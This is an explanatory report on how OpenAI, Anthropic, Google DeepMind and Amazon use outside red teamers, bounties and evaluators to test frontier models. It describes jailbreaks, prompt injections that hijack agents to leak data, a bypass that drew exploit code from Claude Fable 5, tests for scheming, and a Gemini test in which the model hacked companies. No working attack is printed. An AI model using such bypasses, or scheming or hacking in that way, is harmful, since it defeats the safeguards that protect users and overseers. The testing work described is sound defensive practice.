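# Developer-run networks of outside red teamers for frontier AI models

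## What is a red-teaming network, and why did developers form one?

A red-teaming network is a standing pool of people outside an AI company whom it has selected in advance and can call on to attack its models. For each project, the company gives some members access to a model or product and pays them to look for ways it fails or could cause harm. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened the best-documented one, the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, in September 2023, after using outside testers for more than a year without a standing pool. Other developers work with outside testers in other ways.

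### The basic terms

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available when a developer builds them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes specialised models in its definition of frontier AI, along with the agents and robots that people build on top of them.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red teaming as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. The practice came to AI from security work, and according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) it still has that field's adversarial framing. OpenAI kept this framing in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), adopting a definition under which red teams take on "an attacker's mindset and methods".

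To attack a chatbot, a tester usually writes a prompt meant to draw out something the developer does not want, such as a recruitment message for a terrorist group. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual report, in which the tester records the prompt and reply with a category, a risk rating and notes on how they arrived at the rating. When the testers work outside the developer, the exercise is called external red teaming. Developers also run internal teams and automated attacks, in which one AI model generates attacks on another. Automated attackers work at a scale no group of people can match, but OpenAI admitted in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that they often repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that fail. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety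 Research Priorities* (2026), the best current approaches still mix automated and manual attacks.

Red teamers look for problems that a developer's existing tests don't cover, whereas evaluation in the narrower sense measures things the developer already knows to test. For GPT-4, OpenAI wrote fixed sets of prompts on topics such as hate speech and self-harm advice, ran them on successive checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), and used classifiers and human reviewers to estimate how often each version produced forbidden text. Red teaming instead produces a collection of examples. In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, OpenAI warned that red teaming alone cannot show how likely a model is to produce a harmful output, or how severe the harm would be. A red team's failure to find faults is also weak evidence that a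 model has none. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities and that attackers consistently extract harmful behaviour from frontier systems.

Much of the work goes into testing safeguards, the measures that stop or limit harmful use. Developers can train the model itself to refuse requests for illicit advice, and they can add safeguards outside it, such as prompt filters, classifiers that block outputs, monitoring, and closing accounts that break the rules.

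OpenAI calls a red-teaming effort focused on one model, product or area of risk a campaign, and the people who take part in it the cohort. Ahmad and colleagues describe a campaign in four steps. Staff choose the cohort, decide which version of the model it will test, provide the testing interface and instructions, and then sort the results and turn some of them into repeatable tests. The choice of version affects the findings a good deal, because an early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but testing whether the safeguards hold requires a late version.

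The public learns of the results mostly through the system card, if at all. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety testing. For example, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), published within weeks of the network's opening, covers external expert red teaming, evaluations of the main risks, and the measures OpenAI took against them.

### Red teaming and expert probing

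Some outside experts test unreleased models without red-teaming them. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), OpenAI distinguished red teaming from what it calls subject-matter expert probing. Red teaming stress-tests specific safeguards and produces data for building evaluations. In probing, experts try the model on realistic tasks from their own field and fill in structured surveys about how useful it was. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to work through biological scenarios they devised, using a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer any request, however harmful. The experts scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. Since this model had no refusals to get past, the exercise could hardly have tested safeguards. It instead helped assess whether the model could bring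 a motivated beginner materially closer to doing something dangerous.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-teaming exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears, and notes that reports rarely compare the model with what a determined person could do using an ordinary search engine. A tester who gets a model to print a dangerous recipe has shown that the safeguard failed, but not that the recipe would help anyone.

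In practice, the line between red teaming and probing was blurred for years, and probably still is in older documents. OpenAI used the term red teaming for all the work of its GPT-4 testers, whom it recruited to "qualitatively probe, adversarially test, and generally provide feedback". Some of them compared GPT-4 with search engines and found that it shortened research on weapons proliferation, in some cases by several hours. In a footnote to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the term "red team" caused confusion and said it was working towards clearer language. Its 2024 submission to the standards agency still defined red teaming broadly enough to include the search for harmful capabilities, which would mostly count as probing under the 2025 terms. A 2023 count of "red teamers" may therefore include people whom OpenAI would now describe differently.

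### Other ways to bring in outsiders

A standing pool is one of several arrangements for outside red teaming, and their labels overlap. Ahmad and colleagues use "external red teaming" for work by individual experts, academic groups, specialist firms, and members of the public who compete for prizes. The arrangements differ mainly in who chooses the participants and whose methods they use.

A red-teaming network is most similar to a group that a developer recruits for one launch, such as the more than 50 experts who tested GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023. The two may do work that looks identical, but the group recruited for one launch has no standing role afterward.

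A third-party evaluator is an organisation with its own staff and methods. METR, for example, measures how long a task an AI system can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need, and it published a report on GPT-5 after testing the model for OpenAI. OpenAI describes such work as open-ended, meaning that the outside team uses its own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability or risk. A red teamer in a pool usually contributes findings to an assessment in which the developer draws the conclusions.

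In a bug bounty, a company pays people for each qualifying fault they report, so it does not have to choose the testers individually. The public exercises that Ahmad and colleagues cite include Twitter's 2021 algorithmic bias bounty, which invited outsiders to look for bias in one of the company's algorithms. Its organisers called it a "bounty challenge", and it was as much a contest as a bounty.

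In an open contest or arena, many people attack one or more models under common rules, often for a prize. The same paper's example is the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge of 2023, on which the organisation Humane Intelligence published a transparency report.

| Arrangement | Who decides who takes part | Whose methods | Usual basis of payment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing pool | The developer, ahead of any particular project | Testers' own, within the developer's scope | Time spent on a project | OpenAI Red Teaming Network |
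| Group for one launch | The developer, for that launch | Testers' own, within the developer's scope | Work on that launch | GPT-4 red team |
| Third-party evaluator | The evaluator picks its staff; the developer grants access | The evaluator's | A fee or free use of the model, whatever the result; some decline | METR |
| Bug bounty | Largely the people who come forward | Each participant's, within the programme's rules | Each qualifying fault | Twitter's bias bounty |
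| Open contest or arena | Largely the people who enter | Each entrant's, within the contest's rules | Prizes, if any | Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge |

The table is a simplification. Some bounties admit only people the developer invites, and a specialist firm that a developer hires to attack a model falls somewhere between the second and third rows. Some evaluators' staff also work inside the developer with access to some internal systems, which is a closer relationship than any in the table.

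### From DALL·E 2 to the network

OpenAI did preliminary risk assessments of GPT-3, its 2020 text generator, but outside scholars were still testing the model for bias after commercial customers had started using it. When Vox asked about this in 2021, OpenAI policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal said the strategy so far had been to let outside testing and commercial use "happen in parallel", and that perhaps this should change. She later co-wrote OpenAI's paper on external red teaming.

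In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team DALL·E 2, a system that turns written descriptions into pictures, before its release, as Vox reported in *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI took the advice and at first let in only about 400 people, who were its own employees and board members along with hand-picked academics and artists, and only for non-commercial use. This is a fairly strong early case of outside testers affecting a release decision, though OpenAI may have been leaning that way already.

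OpenAI made a larger effort for GPT-4. In August 2022, the month the model finished training, it began to recruit experts, eventually more than 50 of them, in fields from chemistry, nuclear risk and cybersecurity to law, education and healthcare. The testing lasted six months, according to the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of the experts, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got the model to suggest a new nerve agent. The group tested in repeated rounds, on early versions with few safeguards and on later ones with safeguards still in development. Paul Röttger, a specialist in harmful content whom OpenAI approached in the autumn of 2022, told Sifted, a European technology publication, that he tried harmful prompts and reported the bad answers, OpenAI worked on them, and he tried again. Alongside the expert red team, OpenAI arranged a separate assessment by the Alignment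 Research Center, a non-profit organisation, in an early case of third-party evaluation. The center made a preliminary assessment of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in the GPT-4 group. It had chosen people for their research or experience, which favoured those with advanced degrees or industry careers, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought this selection method probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms. Members of the group also had criticisms. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued in a Marketplace interview, *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*, that this kind of testing had to go further. Heather Frase, who examined how GPT-4 might help criminals, called for testing under real conditions of use because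 "things behave differently once they're actually in use", as she was quoted by CSET, her research centre at Georgetown University.

Outside pressure was also growing. In July 2023, OpenAI and other leading developers committed to investing further in red teaming. When it announced the network two months later, OpenAI (2023) said it wanted a community of experts who could inform its work on risk more broadly, "rather than one-off engagements and selection processes" before major model deployments.

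OpenAI did not say what problems the one-off approach had caused, but some are easy to guess. A developer that recruits afresh for each launch has to find and vet testers and arrange confidentiality each time, and then loses touch with people who have just learned where the model is weak. A group formed around a launch is also of little use between launches. OpenAI sometimes red-teams a new product that contains no new model, and it told applicants that they might test models already on the market. It also hoped that members would compare practices and findings with one another outside the campaigns. Lack of time seems a less convincing explanation for forming the network, at least for GPT-4, where testers started about seven months before the release in March 2023.

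The network also changed how OpenAI recruited outside testers. OpenAI had invited the DALL·E 2 researchers and approached the GPT-4 experts, so it could reach only people it already knew of or could find. The network began with an open call, though OpenAI still made the final selection. The company said it would give priority to a range of countries and fields, apparently in response to the bias it had admitted in the GPT-4 group.

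### What OpenAI wants from outside testers

Fourteen months after the network opened, Ahmad and colleagues set out four purposes for external red teaming in general. It can discover new risks that come with new capabilities, new kinds of input and output, or changes in a model's behaviour. It can stress-test mitigations by finding inputs or attacks that get past the safeguards on a model or product. It can add expertise in areas such as medicine, law or a region's politics to assessments that staff could not carry out well alone. It can also provide independent assessment, since having outside experts contribute to the judgement of risk reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest.

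None of the four strictly requires a standing pool, since the GPT-4 group served all of them to some degree. The third is the strongest reason to have one. OpenAI observed in its 2024 submission that no single organisation can easily hire world-class experts in every subject that bears on AI safety, and a pool lets a company call on a virologist or a specialist in election law for a few hours when needed. A standing pool also helps somewhat with the second, because a tester who broke last year's safeguards has a head start on this year's. Independence is harder to achieve this way, because the developer picks the members, pays them and decides which of them see a given model.

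## What has become of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network since 2023?

OpenAI appears to have taken applications for the Red Teaming Network only once, in the autumn of 2023. A year later it still listed the network among the ways it tested its most advanced models. Since then it has mostly written about red teaming in general terms, and it does not seem to have announced a second round or the network's closure. It has also opened a series of narrower calls for outside testers, most for one model or one kind of harm.

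### What OpenAI set up

In the launch post, OpenAI described the members as a "bench" of experts, most of whom would not work on any given project. OpenAI would contact members whose expertise suited a project, and it told applicants not to expect to test every new model. Each member would agree on a time commitment with the company, which could be as little as five hours a year. OpenAI planned to call on members at several stages of a model's or product's development, not only in the weeks before a release.

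OpenAI hoped that members would stay in contact between campaigns. This was probably the most unusual part of the plan, since testers hired for a single launch have little reason to stay in touch. It is hard to know how much contact took place. OpenAI did not describe a forum or a schedule of meetings, and members tested under non-disclosure agreements, which presumably limited what they could tell one another.

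The network was one of several programmes from the start. OpenAI called it a complement to third-party audits. OpenAI also suggested two ways to help without joining: the Researcher Access Program, which provides credits for studying its products, and Evals, an open-source collection of tests that anyone could contribute to.

OpenAI accepted members on a rolling basis until applications closed on 1 December 2023, and aimed to answer every applicant by the end of that year. It said it might re-open applications "for future rounds in the near future". In November 2026, the network's page still listed applications as closed and gave no date for another round.

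It is unclear who runs the network. OpenAI's launch post did not name a person or team in charge, set a term of membership, or promise members a minimum amount of work. This loose structure makes the network's later history hard to follow, because outsiders might not notice whether OpenAI was calling on members every month or had stopped without closing the network.

### The network's name in later documents

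The first large test after the round closed was for GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that more than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions between early March and late June 2024. Some of them quite likely came from the network, since its applicants were due to hear back a few months earlier. But OpenAI called them only "external red teamers", a term that fits members and non-members equally well.

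OpenAI referred to the network more clearly in December 2024, in *Early access for safety testing*, a call for researchers to try its next models. It described its existing testing process as a mix of internal tests, external red teaming, and collaborations with third-party organisations and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes. It gave "our Red Teaming Network" as an example of the external red teaming. This is good evidence that OpenAI still regarded the network as a working part of its testing a year after applications closed, although it does not show how often members were getting work.

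The evidence from 2025 is more ambiguous. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, surveyed AI companies about their safety practices, including external testing before release. OpenAI mentioned the two government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs in connection with its o3 model. It did not mention the network, but little can be concluded from this because the survey asked companies to name organisations and the network is a pool of individual experts.

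The November 2025 post on external testing is somewhat more telling because it does not name the network. OpenAI wrote there that it works with outside experts through "structured red teaming efforts", and in the same passage it named two of its advisory groups, the Global Physician Network and the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. This would have been a natural place to mention the Red Teaming Network if it had still been prominent within the company, but the post was mainly about third-party assessments and covered red teaming only in passing. OpenAI also did not say where it found the panel of biology experts who had tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, so some of them may have been network members.

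OpenAI also did not mention the network in its two main calls for safety testers in 2026, the Safety Bug Bounty in March and the biology bounty in July. In the July announcement, OpenAI (2026) pointed readers who wanted to help in other ways to its safety and security bug bounties. This suggests that the network was not recruiting at the time. Existing members may still have been testing models, since OpenAI would have had no reason to advertise a programme that was closed to new members.

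OpenAI's growing use of automated testing might have reduced its need for the network. In *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI called current approaches to red teaming a bottleneck because they do not scale, and presented an AI model it had trained to find vulnerabilities before wider deployment. However, OpenAI had recruited network members largely for their knowledge of subjects such as law, child safety or linguistics, which an automated attacker doesn't obviously replace.

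None of this is evidence that the network has closed. OpenAI may still be inviting people it accepted in 2023, perhaps without using the network's name, or it may have let the arrangement lapse. The public statements above fit both possibilities. A credit in a recent system card or an account from a member who worked on a recent model would be much better evidence than the wording of blog posts.

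### Early access for researchers

Since 2023, people who want to test OpenAI's models have mostly had to wait for calls with a specific purpose. In the broadest of these, in December 2024, OpenAI invited safety and security researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 for early access to its next frontier models. It argued that models were becoming capable so quickly that it needed new ways to test them, particularly its "o-series" models, which reason at length before they answer.

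The researchers could choose what to test, unlike the cohort in a red-teaming campaign. They could build new evaluations or create controlled demonstrations of how a model's advanced capabilities might cause serious harm if OpenAI took no further precautions. OpenAI asked them to focus on scenarios that were impossible with the models and tools then in wide use. Its examples of suitable research included a comparison of AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks, tests for scheming (when a model covertly pursues its own aims), and AgentHarm, a benchmark for harmful behaviour by AI agents.

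OpenAI said that early access would not replace its formal safety testing or red teaming. It offered early access through a single call with a short window, without the continuing relationship it had promised members of the network.

### The private biology bounties

OpenAI has returned most often to the narrow problem of whether anyone can find a universal jailbreak for dangerous biology questions. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. Developers worry about it more than an isolated failure because a person with a universal jailbreak can keep asking questions and share the method with others.

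The first of these bounties covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks. In *Agent bio bug bounty*, published on 17 July 2025, OpenAI set ten questions on biological and chemical safety. It offered $25,000 to the first tester to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten from a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success.

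OpenAI kept the same prizes for GPT-5 later that summer but made the task harder, at least on paper. Under the rules in *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), the winning prompt had to get past the model's refusals and also avoid triggering moderation. That announcement is dated 5 September, which left its readers only ten days to apply. OpenAI's application listing, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), opened on 25 August and closed on 15 September.

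The GPT-5.5 bounty opened on 23 April 2026, the week of the model's release, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. In *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI limited testing to GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, its coding tool, and cut the number of questions to five. It kept the top prize at $25,000 but no longer listed a separate award for using several prompts. Applicants who missed the first cohort could still join a later one without reapplying.

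On 9 July 2026, less than three weeks after applications for that round closed, OpenAI turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The new OpenAI Bio Bounty Program started with GPT-5.6 and was to cover later frontier models too. GPT-5.5 was to drop out of scope after 27 July. OpenAI took applications on a rolling basis and carried over everyone who had applied to the GPT-5.5 round. In late October, it still listed GPT-5.6 as the newest model in scope.

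This change made the biology bounty look much like a red-teaming network. OpenAI selects testers in advance, puts them under a non-disclosure agreement, and can keep the same people from one model to the next. It already had a group of specialists, since in the three earlier rounds it had sent invitations to "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" while also reviewing new applications. OpenAI did not explain how it compiled the list, but the network would have been an obvious source of names.

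The bounty differs from the network mainly in what testers do and how they earn money. A biologist who spends ten hours attacking a model and finds nothing would still earn something as a network member, but nothing from the bounty unless OpenAI chose to reward partial progress. Because the bounty tests a safeguard against questions that OpenAI wrote beforehand, it can show fairly clearly whether the safeguard held against those testers, but it is poorly suited to discovering dangers that OpenAI had not thought of. The confidentiality terms of the first three rounds covered all prompts, findings and communications, which also makes it difficult for outsiders to know whether anyone succeeded.

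### The public bounty and the open contest

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty that anyone could apply to, for problems that pose a real risk of harm but do not count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Much of it concerns AI agents. Testers can report prompt injections, in which an attacker plants text that takes over someone else's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. They can also report agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. The journalist Tom Quinn reported a maximum reward of $7,500.

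Jailbreaks are out of scope for the public programme. OpenAI's examples of results it would not pay for were rude language and information easily found with a search engine. It said it periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms instead, citing the biology rounds for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The exclusion makes some sense for a programme that pays per report. Outside the listed categories, OpenAI considers a flaw for a reward if it leads directly to user harm and has a distinct fix, and a jailbreak often has no such fix because a slightly different prompt may work just as well. But someone who finds a serious jailbreak in, for example, election advice has no obvious way to report it through the public programme.

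In August 2025, OpenAI also launched an open contest to find new vulnerabilities in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download. The contest was held on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and had a prize pool of $500,000. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, treated it as another change in how the field evaluates models alongside rapid product releases.

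| Call | Applications or entry | What testers do | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Teaming Network | September to 1 December 2023 | Projects to which OpenAI invites them | Time spent |
| Early access for safety testing | December 2024 to 10 January 2025 | Their own evaluations or demonstrations | Not stated in the call |
| ChatGPT agent biology bounty | 17 to 29 July 2025 | Seek one prompt that unlocks ten answers | Up to $25,000 |
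| gpt-oss contest | Opened August 2025 | Look for new vulnerabilities | Share of a $500,000 prize pool |
| GPT-5 biology bounty | 25 August to 15 September 2025 | Seek one prompt that unlocks ten answers | Up to $25,000 |
| Safety Bug Bounty | From 25 March 2026 | Report agent, data and account faults | Up to $7,500 |
| GPT-5.5 biology bounty | 23 April to 22 June 2026 | Seek one prompt that unlocks five answers | Up to $25,000, later $50,000 |
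| Bio Bounty Program | From 9 July 2026, rolling | Seek a universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 and later models | Up to $50,000 |

The later calls reach a narrower range of people than the network did. In 2023, OpenAI asked for anthropologists, economists, and specialists in education and political persuasion. An economist might have been accepted through the early-access call, but the bounties favour people who know biology, security or jailbreaking. OpenAI can still approach experts in other fields directly, as it did for GPT-4, but that again limits it to people it can already find.

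### Autumn 2026

OpenAI does not seem to have opened a new application round for the network in the autumn of 2026, but it did expand other outside testing. On 2 November, it announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would help its staff look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems. The next day, Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) described higher rewards in the Security Bug Bounty and short campaigns, with their own bonus pools, for newly launched features. Both efforts concern software security, so neither provides the sort of subject expertise for which OpenAI created the network.

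Two weeks later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations whose staff would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that they would have access to model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment. This is far more access than OpenAI offered network members in 2023, but individual experts can't apply for it. The bounties appear to be the only calls still open to people outside those organisations who want to test OpenAI's models.

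## What do Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers run?

No other large developer appears to run a public network of individual experts like the one OpenAI opened in 2023. Anthropic, which makes Claude, comes closest. It has gradually turned an invitation-only bug bounty into a standing pool of people who try to break one kind of safeguard. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, works with a small set of outside organisations. Amazon claims to have a "red teaming network" but has disclosed little about it. Its better-documented outside testing comes from hired firms, a private bounty and a university contest.

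### Anthropic's bounty from 2024 to 2026

By the summer of 2024, Anthropic already had an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its public models, run with HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes for other firms. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* described a new part of the bounty. Invited researchers would get early access to an unreleased safeguard and could earn up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as cybersecurity or biological weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

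Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no tech company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. That seems slightly overstated, since Anthropic was already paying invited researchers for finding safety problems. But Anthropic's focus on jailbreaks was unusual. Michael Sellitto, its head of global affairs, told Axios that many earlier bounties had specifically excluded them. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty still does.

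In May 2025, Anthropic ran another round to test an unreleased version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons according to a written list of principles. Participants attacked the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for rewards of up to $25,000. Anthropic started with researchers from the 2024 programme and invited other experienced red teamers to apply (Anthropic, 2025).

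The round was due to end on 18 May. On 22 May, Anthropic announced that the participants would move to a new bounty, which covered the classifiers on its new model, Claude Opus 4, and other safety systems it might develop. Anthropic was still taking applications from newcomers.

Anthropic vetted participants before they joined and kept them when a round ended, which turned a series of bounties into something close to a standing pool. Someone who joined in the autumn of 2024 could have attacked three versions of the safeguard by the following summer, with a head start on each new one. Anthropic also had testers ready when it launched Opus 4. OpenAI made a similar change to its biology bounty more than a year later, in July 2026.

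By March 2026, Anthropic had replaced the bounty's rounds with an ongoing programme, still on HackerOne (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). Applications are open on a rolling basis, and accepted participants can report jailbreaks at any time. Anthropic gives them free access to a test version that matches its most advanced public model and that model's classifiers, so the target presumably changes with each new flagship without anyone having to reapply. The top reward had risen to $35,000.

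Anthropic's participants decide for themselves when to test, whereas OpenAI planned to contact members of its network for suitable projects. Anthropic initiates testing only occasionally, through targeted rounds on classifiers it hopes to launch. Those rounds are the only part of the current programme that clearly takes place before release. The rest tests safeguards that the public can already attack, so an outsider may find the same flaw before a participant does.

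The pool is also much narrower in purpose. Anthropic wants jailbreaks that extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. It shares the questions with participants and grades the answers with an internal rubric. Participants may say publicly that they belong to the programme but may not reveal who else does, which leaves little room for the exchange between members that OpenAI hoped for.

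### The Claude Fable 5 programme

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened a separate HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, after an incident that had started outside its bounty. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it produced code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government placed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

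Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed no unique capability, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the method in more than 99% of cases, and brought Fable 5 back on 1 July.

Even if a participant had found this problem, it might have fallen outside the bounty's scope. In March, Anthropic was asking only for jailbreaks that revealed information about biological threats, though the 2024 programme had also covered cybersecurity. The new programme gave security researchers somewhere to send such findings. Anthropic said it would review their submissions but did not mention a reward in the announcement.

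In July, Anthropic also published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new stays at 0. Amazon's method would presumably rate low if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same. But Anthropic drafted the scale shortly after the dispute over that method, and a government might reasonably care more that someone had got past the safeguard at all.

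### Anthropic's other programmes and partners

Anthropic also has an External Researcher Access Program, which is not a testing pool but gives AI safety and alignment researchers free credits, usually worth $1,000, to use Claude through its API. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the credits cover only the company's standard models and do not exempt anyone from its usage rules, so a researcher who uses them for jailbreaking may face the same enforcement as any other user. Anthropic directs people who specialise in jailbreaks to the bounty, and people who already work closely with one of its employees can ask for an exemption.

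"Red Team Access" is another misleading name. It is a tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes Claude's blocks on security work for approved users. Security teams and testing firms in this tier use Claude to help simulate attacks on systems they have permission to test, rather than testing Claude itself (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). Individual researchers cannot currently join.

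Anthropic has published less about its arrangements with subject experts, so they are harder to describe. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), it presented a project on biological risks as a test of its approach, and argued that red teaming in such fields takes a lot of time and expertise. In *Challenges in red teaming AI systems*, it said it had continued to build outside partnerships for national security risks. It also worked with outside organisations on other topics, including a counter-extremism group on radicalisation.

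*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) credits Anthropic with external red teaming partly because of its work with biosecurity experts. It also notes that Anthropic took part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge and gave the US government's AI safety institute access to new models before and after release. These records show that outside experts tested Claude, but they contain little about the terms and do not show whether Anthropic keeps the same experts from one system card to the next.

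Anthropic does not seem to recruit these experts through an open call. In its notes on the research credits, it said it reserves access to non-public models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", which suggests separate agreements with chosen partners rather than a pool that people can join. Government testers appear to have the most secure position among these partners. In June 2026, Anthropic promised designated US agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and said it would assign technical staff to work with the government's evaluators.

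### Google DeepMind

Google has used outside groups to test Gemini since 2023. The technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes a small set of independent organisations chosen for their expertise in particular fields. Google set the scope of the testing, and each group designed its own methods and prompts and wrote its own report. The work on Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, combined structured evaluations with probing and open-ended red teaming.

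The groups had several weeks of black-box access to a checkpoint, so they could send it prompts and read the replies but not examine its internal workings. They did not get the model's weights or the version from before safety training. Those who used the API could turn some safety filters off, but Google wanted most testing done with the filters on, so that testers would see what an ordinary user would see. This setup was better suited to testing the product than the model's underlying capabilities.

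Google now calls this arrangement its External Safety Testing Program. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes outside groups that still developed their own methods and wrote their reports independently. Google's specialists then reviewed the transcripts, rated the severity of the outputs and noted whether any crossed the company's Critical Capability Levels, which are thresholds for severe risk. They passed the findings to the teams that build the models and the teams that set product policy.

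Google's programme combines features of third-party evaluation and a developer's own red team. The outside groups choose their methods, as METR does, but Google decides how serious their findings are. The groups amount to a standing pool only if the same ones return for each model, which Google has not made clear. Some continuity seems likely, because the programme has existed in some form across several generations of Gemini.

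Google has often left the testers' names out of its safety documents. Its April 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention external testing, according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Twelve days later, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without identifying them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later criticized Google for not naming the testers of Gemini 3 Pro, arguing that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts in Google's account. Google has also said that "external raters" take part in red teaming the Gemini app, but the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, notes that it did not name them.

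The public record of who tests Gemini, and how, is probably incomplete, because some tests become public only much later. In September 2026, *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* (Schoon, 2026) reported that, after a Wall Street Journal investigation, Google had confirmed an incident from a test in May.

Google does not appear to have a public network that individual red teamers can apply to join. The program with the closest name is the Gemini App Trusted Tester Program, for which Google sought applicants in June 2026. Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?* described it as a way for "power users" to try unreleased features and give feedback. Google was not recruiting people to look for safety problems.

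Google's other outside work goes mainly through institutions. The AZB's *Google DeepMind Launches AI Bioresilience Program* reported in July 2026 that the company had formed more than 15 partnerships over the past year with government agencies, biosecurity organisations and research institutions. They include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute. Google also uses expert red teaming to study whether Gemini could help someone misuse biology, but it is unclear whether these partners do that testing.

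*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents a different kind of outside check, which uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmark results. This could make Google's test scores more credible, but it doesn't give red teamers new access to Google's models.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google says it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves it a lot of discretion. It also releases models quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed seven cards published or updated between 26 August and 5 November 2026. A small set of groups that each need weeks for a test could probably not examine every release in depth.

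### Amazon's "red teaming network"

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks from AI, including Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. In its framework, Amazon refers to "our red teaming network" and says it continues to build a network of internal and external red teamers. Some of them are experts in the severe risks the framework covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and the automation of AI research. Amazon says these experts give it early warning of dangerous capabilities and help it choose safeguards.

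Amazon has said little else about the network. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) repeats the passage word for word, without giving the network's size or explaining how people join. The network includes Amazon's own employees, so it is not a pool of outsiders like OpenAI's. The passage appears in a list of ways Amazon supports safety research, alongside academic awards and industry forums. "Network" may therefore be a loose term for the various people who test Amazon's models, with no formal membership.

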